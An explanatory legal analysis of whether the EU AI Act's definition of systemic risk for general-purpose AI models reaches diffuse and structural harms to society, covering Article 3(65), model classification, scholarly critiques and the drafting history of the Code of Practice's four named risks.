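# Systemic risk in the EU AI Act: does it cover harms to society that are neither safety nor security problems?

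## What is systemic risk in the EU AI Act, and how does it relate to safety and security?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it covers products that use AI, such as software that sorts job applications. One chapter covers the large models that such products increasingly run on, including the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because the law treats those models as a source of "systemic risk".

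The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the legal definition of systemic risk. Paraphrased, it is a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale along the value chain, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The value chain runs from a model's developer, through the firms that build products on the model, to the people who use or are affected by those products. Fundamental rights are those in the EU Charter, such as non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression.

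### Systems by use, models by capability

The Act distinguishes AI systems from AI models. A model is a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system, as the European Commission explains in its published answers to common questions. For example, a chatbot is a system, and the language model that produces its replies is a model, even if one company makes both.

The rules for AI systems depend on how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The next tier covers high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk management system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes are meant to ensure that people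 know when they are dealing with a machine or synthetic content. The Act sets no rules for the remaining systems, which were estimated at 85% of all AI systems when the law was first proposed.

A scheme of this kind is hard to apply to a model with many uses. The same language model can write a birthday poem, which is an unregulated use, or rank job applicants, which is a high-risk one. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) traces how legislators addressed this problem. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 was mainly about harmonising the market for AI systems. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 surprised legislators, and the European Parliament's draft of June 2023 was the first to take full account of it. Several member states, including France and Germany, contested the Parliament's approach that autumn. The negotiators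 settled the matter on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session.

Gstrein and colleagues describe the AI Act as a hybrid, largely a product-safety law but with some elements that protect fundamental rights. Product-safety law typically starts from an identifiable product that injures an identifiable person. Harms to society, such as harmful changes in the labour market or in public debate, fit this pattern poorly.

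For models, the legislators therefore chose capability as the test. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

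The top tier consists of models with high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider may rebut the presumption with evidence that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Safety measures do not generally take a model out of the tier, because the Commission considers that a well-guarded model still presents systemic risk, though at an acceptable level.

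### Who has to do what, and since when

The model rules apply only to providers. A provider is a company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. An employer that buys chatbot licences for its staff is not a provider. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model is normally not one either, although it may have duties under the rules for systems. A firm that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change is significant, and the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The model rules therefore bind only the provider, even when a harm results from how thousands of firms use the model.

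Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at the level of the Union;
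- track serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and intrusion.

Whether the Act covers harms to society depends on the second of these duties, which is worded very generally. Much of the practical detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, published on 10 July 2025, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

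The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the Safety and Security Chapter is for the few whose models carry systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. A provider that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show the Commission by other means that it meets them.

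The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible for supervision. Its powers took effect a year after the duties did. In 2026, an amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The later dates below come from the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
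| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties; transparency rules apply to chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties extend to models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
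| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk systems inside regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The postponement does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the amendment was still being negotiated. During the first year, the Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them, which it intends to keep using as its first tool. If these are not enough, it can now request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce a risk, impose a fine of up to 3% of global annual turnover, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists these powers. As of early October 2026, the Office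 has held them for about two months, so there is very little evidence of how it will use them.

### Safety and security

The title of the Safety and Security Chapter joins two ideas that cover most of what governments have so far meant by AI risk.

Safety, in the narrow sense, is protection against harm from malfunction or accident. Arnold and Toner (2021) warned in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that even the most advanced AI tools can fail unpredictably, and that such failures can cripple the hospitals, power plants or financial markets that rely on them. Security is protection against hostile actors, who may use AI to cause harm, for example by cloning a voice to commit fraud, or may attack the AI itself, for example by stealing a model.

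Officials use the words less strictly. In a statement to Parliament about the country's AI Security Institute on 24 February 2025, a UK minister included among the institute's concerns risks that come "from the models themselves", not only from malicious users (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The narrow definitions would class risks from the models themselves as safety risks rather than security risks.

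The UK and US governments have also renamed their AI safety institutes. On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". On 3 June 2025 the US government announced that its AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

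EU law differs from the institute's approach because the EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, which cover discrimination and freedom of expression. The institute's new name may not mean much in itself, since the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that its work would not change.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Some harms are neither safety nor security problems. The usual reference is the essay *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which observes that analysts had been sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse, and argues for adding a structural perspective.

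An example of an accident is a self-driving car misreading its surroundings and hitting somebody. An example of misuse is a criminal sending deepfakes to trick people into handing over their passwords. An example of structural risk is a labour market in which AI makes it steadily more attractive to replace staff with software. People lose their jobs, even though the software does what its buyers wanted and nobody has attacked anyone.

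Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that describing a harm as accident or misuse focuses on the last step before it, and so on one agent whose behaviour could have prevented it. An engineer could have been more careful, for example, or a criminal could have been denied access to the tool. When the causes are structural, changing any one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one reading, which historians still dispute, the railways helped cause the First World War while working exactly as intended.

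They allowed structure to overlap with the other two categories, though, and one of their cases is an accident with structural causes. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Commentators first blamed its vision system, which would make the crash a plain accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

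Later writers have seen this overlap as a problem. *Structural* could describe risks in which structural causes are especially important, but a footnote in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that this category would have vague boundaries. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a simpler explanation in a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He wrote that calling a problem structural suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

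Shah's gloss suggests why legislating here is difficult: a legal duty must fall on somebody, and nobody is obviously at fault. But a law can still require a company to look for a risk and reduce it without accusing the company of wrongdoing, as the AI Act does with its duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

*Structural harm* is harm that comes from how AI changes institutions, incentives or relations of power, without any one accident or attack. *Diffuse harm* is harm spread thinly over many people or a long time, with no single identifiable cause. Harm is often both, as when privacy gradually erodes because AI makes personal data easier to collect and sell. But harm can also be structural without being diffuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI might help a state locate its rivals' nuclear submarines, which would push even defensively minded governments to strike first in a crisis.

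Neither term means the same as "systemic risk" in the Act. Some researchers have used that phrase for something close to structural harm. Gstrein and colleagues, for example, cite a 2023 report by Maham and Küspert that uses "systemic risks" to mean the centralisation of power, societal disruption and ideological homogenisation. The Act's category is wider. *Recital 110*, in the Act's preamble, gives examples that range from major accidents and chemical weapons to harmful bias and damage to democratic processes, so a large enough accident or attack can also be a systemic risk.

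The definition of systemic risk mentions effects on society as a whole, in addition to safety and public security. It is unclear whether this gives EU law a third category of AI harm besides accidents and attacks and, if so, whether any company must look for such harms and do something about them.

The official documents differ in which risks they name. The Code of Practice requires every signatory with a model in the top tier to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. When the European Commission announced the start of enforcement, it named the same four as examples of the large-scale harm that providers of such models must address, and added threats to fundamental rights, which are not on the Code's compulsory list.

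## Which harms can the legal definition of systemic risk reach?

The Act's definition of systemic risk bears on which models belong in the top tier and determines which harms the providers of those models have to assess. A harm to society can therefore fall outside the law either because the model that causes it is not in the top tier or because the harm does not count as a systemic risk.

The definition is one long sentence in Article 3(65). In the text on the European Commission's site, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

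- it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models";
- it has "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on any of five interests: fundamental rights, society as a whole, public health, public security and safety;
- it "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

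Article 3 also defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A harm therefore counts even if it hasn't happened yet, as long as it is reasonably foreseeable.

Of the five interests, public health, safety and public security are the ones usually associated with accidents and attacks. Fundamental rights and society as a whole cover much more than accidents and attacks, and Article 3 doesn't explain what "society as a whole" means. The definition may be wider still when a model's impact on the market comes from its reach. Read literally, the definition doesn't require harm to any of the five interests in that case, so even environmental damage, which isn't on the list, might qualify. Some harm would still be necessary, because the Act defines risk in terms of harm.

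The value chain condition is probably the easiest to meet, because the risk only has to be capable of spreading from the model into the products that other firms build on it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of a leading language model with systematically biased outputs, which would carry the same bias into hiring, lending and content moderation at once.

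The definition uses "impact" both for what a model can do ("high-impact") and for what follows from it ("significant impact"). Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, who warns that these overlapping terms may confuse the source of a risk with the extent of its effects.

Recital 110's examples of systemic risk include discriminatory content and damage to democratic processes, so the legislators were probably not thinking only of accidents and attacks. Recitals are evidence of what legislators intended, but they are not binding and cannot override the articles they explain. Discriminatory content is therefore a systemic risk only if it also meets the conditions in Article 3(65), the most demanding of which is that the risk be "specific" to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models.

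### What "specific" means

Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. These readings differ widely when applied to, for example, a political group that uses a language model to write thousands of false local news stories before an election. The newest models can do this, but older models already can to some extent.

One reading, which might be called the *kind-of-risk* reading, requires the whole category of risk to be found only in the most advanced models. Election disinformation would then fall outside the definition, since older models also support disinformation campaigns. Hacker and colleagues point out that older models can also support cyberattacks and bioterrorism, so this reading could exclude most other risks too, including those that recital 110 mentions.

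On the *level-of-risk* reading, the category of risk may be old, but the most advanced models must make the risk markedly greater. The false news stories would count if a new model made such a campaign much more likely to succeed or much more damaging, for instance by tailoring each story to its reader and running the whole campaign unsupervised. They would not count if the new model only wrote the same stories in better prose. Hacker and colleagues give the example of weapons of mass destruction, where an older model may offer an attacker a little help and a frontier model a lot more.

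The *shared-capability* reading is the broadest. It requires only that the risk come from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if older models have it too. Writing text is such a capability, so the false news stories would count even if the new model had not made anything worse. Large-scale discrimination and false output could also be systemic risks.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open formulation, but they conclude that the level-of-risk reading prevails, for two reasons. First, the Act defines risk in terms of probability and severity, so risk comes in degrees. Second, under Recital 110, systemic risks increase with model capabilities, which also suggests a difference of degree.

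Their other arguments oppose the shared-capability reading. Article 51, which covers model classification, ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and to the amount of computation used in training. This would make little sense if an ordinary ability to produce text were enough. The Code of Practice lists relevant capabilities more narrowly, with entries such as offensive cyber capabilities. Finally, they cite paragraphs 34 and 35 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which they read as assuming that high-impact capabilities exclude generic text or image generation.

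The argument from the guidelines is weaker than it looks, because neither paragraph 34 nor paragraph 35 mentions generic text generation. Paragraph 34 allows a provider to show that its model presents no systemic risk by proving that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, on the grounds that systemic risks are specific to such capabilities. Paragraph 35 lists the evidence a provider should submit, such as benchmark results, the number of parameters (the internal values a model learns in training) and the tools the model is expected to use.

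If writing text were a high-impact capability, every language model would have it, and no provider of a language model could use the procedure in paragraph 34. So the Commission presumably means something more demanding by the term. But these paragraphs are about which models belong in the systemic-risk tier, and they don't settle which harms a provider must assess once its model is there. A lawyer could still argue that harms from ordinary text generation count for a model that is advanced in other respects.

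Paragraph 5 of the same guidelines, which Hacker and colleagues don't cite on this point, seems to be stronger evidence against the shared-capability reading. In it, the European Commission paraphrases the Act and describes systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A risk that older models present to the same degree is hardly specific to the most advanced ones. However, the paraphrase is compatible with both the kind-of-risk and the level-of-risk readings.

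The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so providers have good reason to follow them unless the Court interprets the Act differently.

The level-of-risk reading appears to be the best of the three as the text stands, since it gives the word "specific" a meaning and still leaves harms for the definition to cover. But it doesn't settle how large the increase must be or which older models a provider should compare its own with. Hacker and colleagues require a "significant" increase but don't put a number on it. The choice of comparison could matter a lot, because a harm that grows a little with every generation of models might never be markedly greater than in the previous generation, even though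 it would be markedly greater than in the models of five years earlier.

This reading also means that a risk isn't systemic if it is about the same in advanced and less advanced models, however high it is in absolute terms. Hacker and colleagues accept this as law but criticise it as policy. It makes the word "specific" a serious obstacle for harms to society, and the drafters of the Code of Practice relied on that word too. Although Recital 110 lists discriminatory content as an example, a provider that finds its new model no more discriminatory than its old one can argue that it has found no systemic risk.

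### Does a harm to society have to be a harm to the market?

The definition also requires a significant impact on the Union market. A model that discriminates against a minority or makes public debate worse does obvious harm, but its effect on the market may be much harder to identify.

Hacker and colleagues set out a narrow and a broad reading. On the narrow reading, "market" refers to economic or commercial interests. The argument for it is partly historical. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it, and the AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules for the internal market. The Act also grew out of product-safety law. On this view, the legislators protected health, rights and society only to the extent that harm to them also disturbs trade.

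The broad reading treats the market as something that law creates and regulates, with fundamental rights among its foundations. An attack on those rights would then be an attack on the market as the EU has set it up. Hacker and colleagues prefer this reading for several reasons. Article 3(65) refers to an impact on the market due to negative effects on fundamental rights, so harm to rights must at least be able to produce such an impact. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers far more than commercial transactions. Article 1 includes the protection of fundamental rights among the Act's aims.

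They concede that the wording isn't conclusive. If every serious violation of rights were automatically an impact on the market, the words about the market would add nothing, and courts usually try to give each part of a provision some meaning. But the narrow reading fits badly with recital 110, whose example of damage to democratic processes is not a commercial harm. The treaty basis doesn't require the narrow reading either. Hacker and colleagues observe that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rests on the same treaty article and contains no comparable market test.

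The constitutional dispute may matter less in practice, because a model can also meet the test through its reach. A model that thousands of European firms use plainly has a commercial impact on the market. Its provider would struggle to argue that a harm to society fails the test merely because the harm is not economic. A provider would have a better argument if a serious harm affected only a few people or came from a model with few users, but such cases are not typical of harms to society as a whole.

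### Which models are in the tier

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This presumption makes the capability criterion workable because developers rarely know in advance exactly how capable a model will be, but they do know roughly how much computing they have bought. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) reports estimates that around twenty-five models, all from private companies, had passed this threshold by 2025.

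Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or of learning that its model will meet it. The notification can come before training is complete. The provider may attach arguments that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and according to the Commission's guidelines, the arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments and stop when it informs the provider that it has accepted them. After that, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

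### Are high-impact capabilities enough?

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it meets "any" of the listed conditions. High-impact capabilities are one of these conditions, so they appear to be sufficient. Hacker and colleagues argue instead that they are necessary but not sufficient, and that a model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, the law would treat every frontier model as dangerous, even one that could not do systemic harm.

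Article 52 gives them some support. It allows a provider to argue that its model presents no systemic risk even though the model meets the requirement of high-impact capabilities. This provision would be pointless if every model with those capabilities presented systemic risk. The European Commission also accepts in its guidelines that such a model might, in some cases, present no systemic risk.

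Their example is poor, though. They suggest that a model might be harmless because near-perfect safeguards stop it from producing dangerous output. The Commission counts safeguards only as a way of meeting the duty to mitigate risk, not as a ground for leaving the tier. A model can therefore leave the tier only because of a characteristic of the model itself, and the guidelines give no example of one.

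The best reconciliation seems to be that high-impact capabilities are enough to put a model in the tier, but not always enough to keep it there. The difference is mostly procedural. Nobody has to prove a systemic risk before the duties begin, which helps with harms to society because they are often difficult to prove in advance. The provider of a model in the tier can't postpone its risk assessment until the Commission has identified a harm, because the assessment is how the provider is meant to find out whether there is one.

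### When the Commission designates a model

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from a panel of independent scientific experts. It bases the decision on Annex XIII. Two online copies of the Act, Prighter's *Annex XIII* and artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduce the criteria, which in paraphrase are:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
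- the amount of computation used in training, or substitutes such as its cost, duration or energy use;
- the types of input and output, with biological sequences as one example;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools;
- the model's reach in the internal market, which the Commission must presume to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
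- the number of registered end-users.

Five of the annex's criteria describe the model and how its developer built it, and two concern how many people or firms use it. Those two could make the annex important for diffuse harms, which may depend more on the number of users than on the model's sophistication. A very popular chatbot with modest abilities might affect public debate more than a highly capable one that only a few laboratories use. The annex sets no figure for end-users. According to *Recital 111*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission should make an overall assessment, so the criteria probably don't all have to support the same conclusion.

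But there is a tension between the annex and the definition. Article 51 allows the Commission to designate a model for having an *impact* equivalent to high-impact capabilities, and recital 111 mentions a significant impact on the market due to reach as an alternative to high capabilities. Article 3(65), however, requires every systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and counts reach only as a cause of the impact on the market. The provider of the modest but popular chatbot could therefore argue, after designation, that it has no systemic risks to assess because its model lacks high-impact capabilities.

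A court would probably avoid a reading that made this kind of designation pointless, and could do so by treating an equivalent impact as a substitute for high-impact capabilities throughout the Act. But the Act doesn't state this, and recital 111 is based on the premise that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. If the Commission ever wants to use reach to bring a model with diffuse social effects into the systemic-risk tier, this wording is likely to be one of the main arguments against doing so.

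Hacker and colleagues see the focus on advanced models as a basic mistake, because systemic risk should be defined by the harms themselves rather than by how advanced the model is. They cite image generators well behind the frontier that people use to make fake nude pictures of real women and girls, and old AI software in banks that causes recurring failures. They also describe a "moving target problem": as new models appear, an older one may no longer be among the most advanced and may lose its classification, even though its risks and uses have not changed.

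The Commission accepts part of the premise, since its guidelines state that the level of capability that counts as high-impact will change over time. But the problem may be less serious than Hacker and colleagues suggest. The Commission asks whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. Article 52 provides for later reassessment of models that the Commission has designated, but has no similar procedure for models that entered the tier through their own capabilities. It is therefore not clear that an old model leaves the tier just because a better one has appeared.

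Hacker and colleagues don't object to limiting the duties to certain providers. A threshold may spare small firms a large burden, give everyone a clear rule or direct the regulator's resources to the most likely sources of harm. They propose stating the threshold openly as a limit on who has duties and removing it from the definition of systemic risk. This would add no models to the tier, but it would stop providers already there from excluding a harm merely because older models also cause it.

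### A biological model outside the rules

A model may fall outside the tier even when it poses a risk that the legislators clearly had in mind. One example is ESM3, a model for designing proteins. A user supplies some information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function, and ESM3 predicts the rest. This lets users design proteins that do not occur in nature. The largest versions are available only through the developer's servers, but anyone can download the smallest.

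In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared ESM3's capabilities with a seven-step account of a biological attack. They judged that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier, including designing a dangerous agent and weaponising it. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and based on the model's documentation, and they cite researchers who think current biological tools add little to the real risk. But their legal argument requires only that the risk be plausible enough that someone has to assess it.

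The current rules on systemic risk probably don't cover ESM3, a model that generates proteins. Only a general-purpose model can be in the systemic risk tier, and under the Commission's rule of thumb, a general-purpose model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Qureshi and colleagues consider whether ESM3's range of tasks within biology might amount to "significant generality", which the Act doesn't define. They conclude that the Act is ambiguous on this point and that the guidelines resolve the ambiguity against including biological models. The Commission's examples of models outside the rules include one trained specifically for modelling weather patterns or physical systems, which seems rather similar to ESM3.

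ESM3 also falls below the computation threshold for the presumption. Qureshi and colleagues put the training of its smallest version at about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of that threshold. This seems too high for that version. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of units of training data, and then by six. With the figures in their paper (1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion units), this gives less than 10²² operations. If that is right, the version that anyone can download also falls below the much lower threshold that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

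The exclusion fits poorly with other parts of the law. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input or output that may justify designation, and recital 110 mentions the lowering of barriers to weapons development. A defender of the guidelines could reply that the annex refers to general models that also handle biological sequences. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3, preferably while revising its guidelines. The guidelines do allow that, in exceptional cases, a model may be general without meeting the rule of thumb. Amending the Act so that a model could be in the tier without being general-purpose would be a more thorough remedy, but it would take much longer.

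The same barrier applies to harms to society. An algorithm that only ranks job applicants or selects posts for a social network is not a general-purpose model, so it cannot have systemic risk in the sense of Article 3(65), however large or diffuse its effects are. Other rules may cover it, including the Act's rules for high-risk uses.

### Does the open wording help or hurt?

So far the definition has looked too narrow in several places, but Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, criticises it for being too indefinite. He argues that the legislators did not know what harm general-purpose models would do, and wrote a category into the law that preserves this ignorance. He calls this the institutionalisation of uncertainty. He does not argue against regulating the models.

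Carey's argument is partly scientific and partly legal. Laws that regulate risk depend on experts to identify the dangers, and he thinks the science of general-purpose models isn't yet advanced enough for this. Even established expertise can be wrong. His example is EU fisheries law, which regulated the mesh of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, because scientists believed this would protect stocks. Experts later questioned the practice, since catching the largest fish removed those most likely to produce large offspring. With AI, regulators and courts must look for experts on a type of risk that became a legal category through political bargaining.

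The legal part concerns predictability, because people need to know in advance what the law expects of them. Carey argues that the tests for systemic risk are based on models that already exist. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the best on record, so the definition depends on which models exist at the time. The computation threshold is also based on the performance of past models, and the Commission will have to revise it as technology changes. Neither test describes what the harm is. Carey calls this an "empty formula-like obscurity", a phrase borrowed from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann.

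This criticism is too strong for the computation threshold. A developer has to plan and buy its computing before a large training run, so it can generally tell whether its model will cross 10²⁵ operations. The threshold may still be a poor measure of danger, and Carey makes a good case that it is, because a smaller model built into critical infrastructure could pose a systemic risk and a larger one might pose none. The criticism is much stronger for the harms, because a provider that knows its model is in the tier may still have no idea whether it must assess, say, the model's effect on trust in the news.

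Carey's second objection is that the job of filling this gap falls largely to the companies that create the risk. They have most of the technical expertise, and they took part in the consultations on the Code of Practice. He expects them to favour risks they can measure and model technically. If he is right, harms to society will tend to get less attention even where the definition is broad enough to include them, because it is easier to test whether a model can find a software vulnerability than whether it weakens democracy.

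Carey also criticises the Act's distinction between models and systems. The Act requires a model's provider to manage systemic risk, but harms appear when people use the finished system. For general-purpose systems that aren't in a high-risk category, the Act imposes few duties beyond transparency. The model's provider may therefore see little of the harm, and the company that does see it may not have to assess it.

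The main reply to Carey is that open wording lets the law adapt. Recital 111 calls for the threshold to change as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary and to supplement the benchmarks, and Article 52 allows it to update the criteria in Annex XIII. A closed list of harms drawn up when the negotiators reached their deal in December 2023 could have included only the harms people foresaw then. Carey himself notes that the original scheme, with its fixed categories of use, coped badly with the arrival of ChatGPT.

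The reply is convincing about models but less so about harms. The Commission's powers under Articles 51 and 52 cover thresholds, benchmarks and criteria for designation. They don't allow it to rewrite Article 3(65), so it can't add a new type of harm or remove the word "specific". Unless legislators amend the law, its coverage of harms can adapt only through interpretation. The broad phrase "society as a whole" makes that easier, since it can include a harm that nobody had thought of in 2023.

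Carey's criticism that the category is too loose is also compatible with Hacker and colleagues' criticism that it is too narrow, because the list of protected interests is loose and the specificity requirement is tight. A provider that would prefer not to assess a harm to society can argue both that nobody has defined the harm and that older models cause it anyway.

Legal scholars have only begun to work through these questions. In April 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* introduced a commentary on the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, produced with the University of Cambridge. The commentary started with the chapter containing Articles 51 and 52, and the editors planned to add other parts over time. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable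 interpretation", and the commentary aims to present the strongest arguments on each side.

Until the Court of Justice rules on Article 3(65), the provider will usually be the first to interpret it, when deciding which risks to assess. The Commission can challenge that interpretation, but it first has to notice that the provider left out a risk. A provider that wants more certainty than the definition offers is likely to consult the Code of Practice, whose drafters had to turn the same definition into a list of risks.

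## How did the drafts of the Code of Practice arrive at four named risks?

The AI Act largely left it to the Code of Practice to list the systemic risks. Under Article 56, the Code should identify the type and nature of these risks, and recital 116 calls the result a taxonomy. The thirteen experts who wrote the Code were chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, three of which dealt with systemic risk. They published three drafts before the final text. The first draft named six risks that every top-tier provider had to assess, the second five and the third four.

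### From six risks to four

The AI Office published the first draft of the Code of Practice on 14 November 2024, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), a guide by the law firm Freshfields. The draft named six systemic risks, which another law firm, Latham & Watkins, lists as cyber offences; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated use of models for AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

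The manipulation entry was broad. Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary on a legal news site, lists large-scale disinformation, loss of trust in the media and oversimplification of knowledge under it. Loss of trust in the media is a diffuse harm, since it usually builds up over years and nobody can trace it to a single event. The first draft of the Code therefore named at least one diffuse harm as a systemic risk.

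The list was still open at this stage. The AI Office's feedback survey, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), let participants say what makes a risk systemic, which risks to add to the main list, and how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Participants had 500 characters for each answer.

The second draft came out on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) reduced the six risks to five in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* without removing any subject. They moved automated AI research into the entry on loss of control, which they renamed "loss of human oversight".

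Discrimination stayed on the list, but only if it was illegal and large-scale. The drafters gave the example of a model that many firms use for high-stakes automated decisions, or that passes illegal patterns of discrimination on to many products. They excluded intentional misuse and attributed the risk to model "propensities", meaning a model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. This wording was awkward because the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact *capabilities*. The manipulation entry in the same draft referred to those capabilities explicitly.

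The second draft also listed additional risks that signatories committed to consider when looking for further systemic risks. These included privacy infringements, surveillance, and large-scale harm to democratic processes, economic stability, the environment or human agency. The list also included failures that might follow if whole systems came to rely on a few models. This harm is structural because no single firm creates the dependence by choosing a popular model.

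The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination from the compulsory list to a list of risks "for potential consideration", which also included privacy, the environment, democratic processes and false content. Human agency and reliance on a few models no longer appeared among the examples.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
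|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory, with a narrower description | Compulsory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory if illegal | For potential consideration | Not one of the four; within the types of risk a signatory must work through |
| Democratic processes | Compulsory as part of manipulation | Compulsory as part of manipulation; other harms on the additional list | For potential consideration | Not a separate entry among the four; within the types of risk a signatory must work through |
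| Privacy | Example of a possible further risk | On the additional list | For potential consideration | Not one of the four; within the types of risk a signatory must work through |
| Environment | Not one of the six | On the additional list | For potential consideration | Not one of the four; within the types of risk a signatory must work through |

Privacy and the environment were therefore never compulsory. The third draft weakened their position, but the larger changes were to discrimination and democracy.

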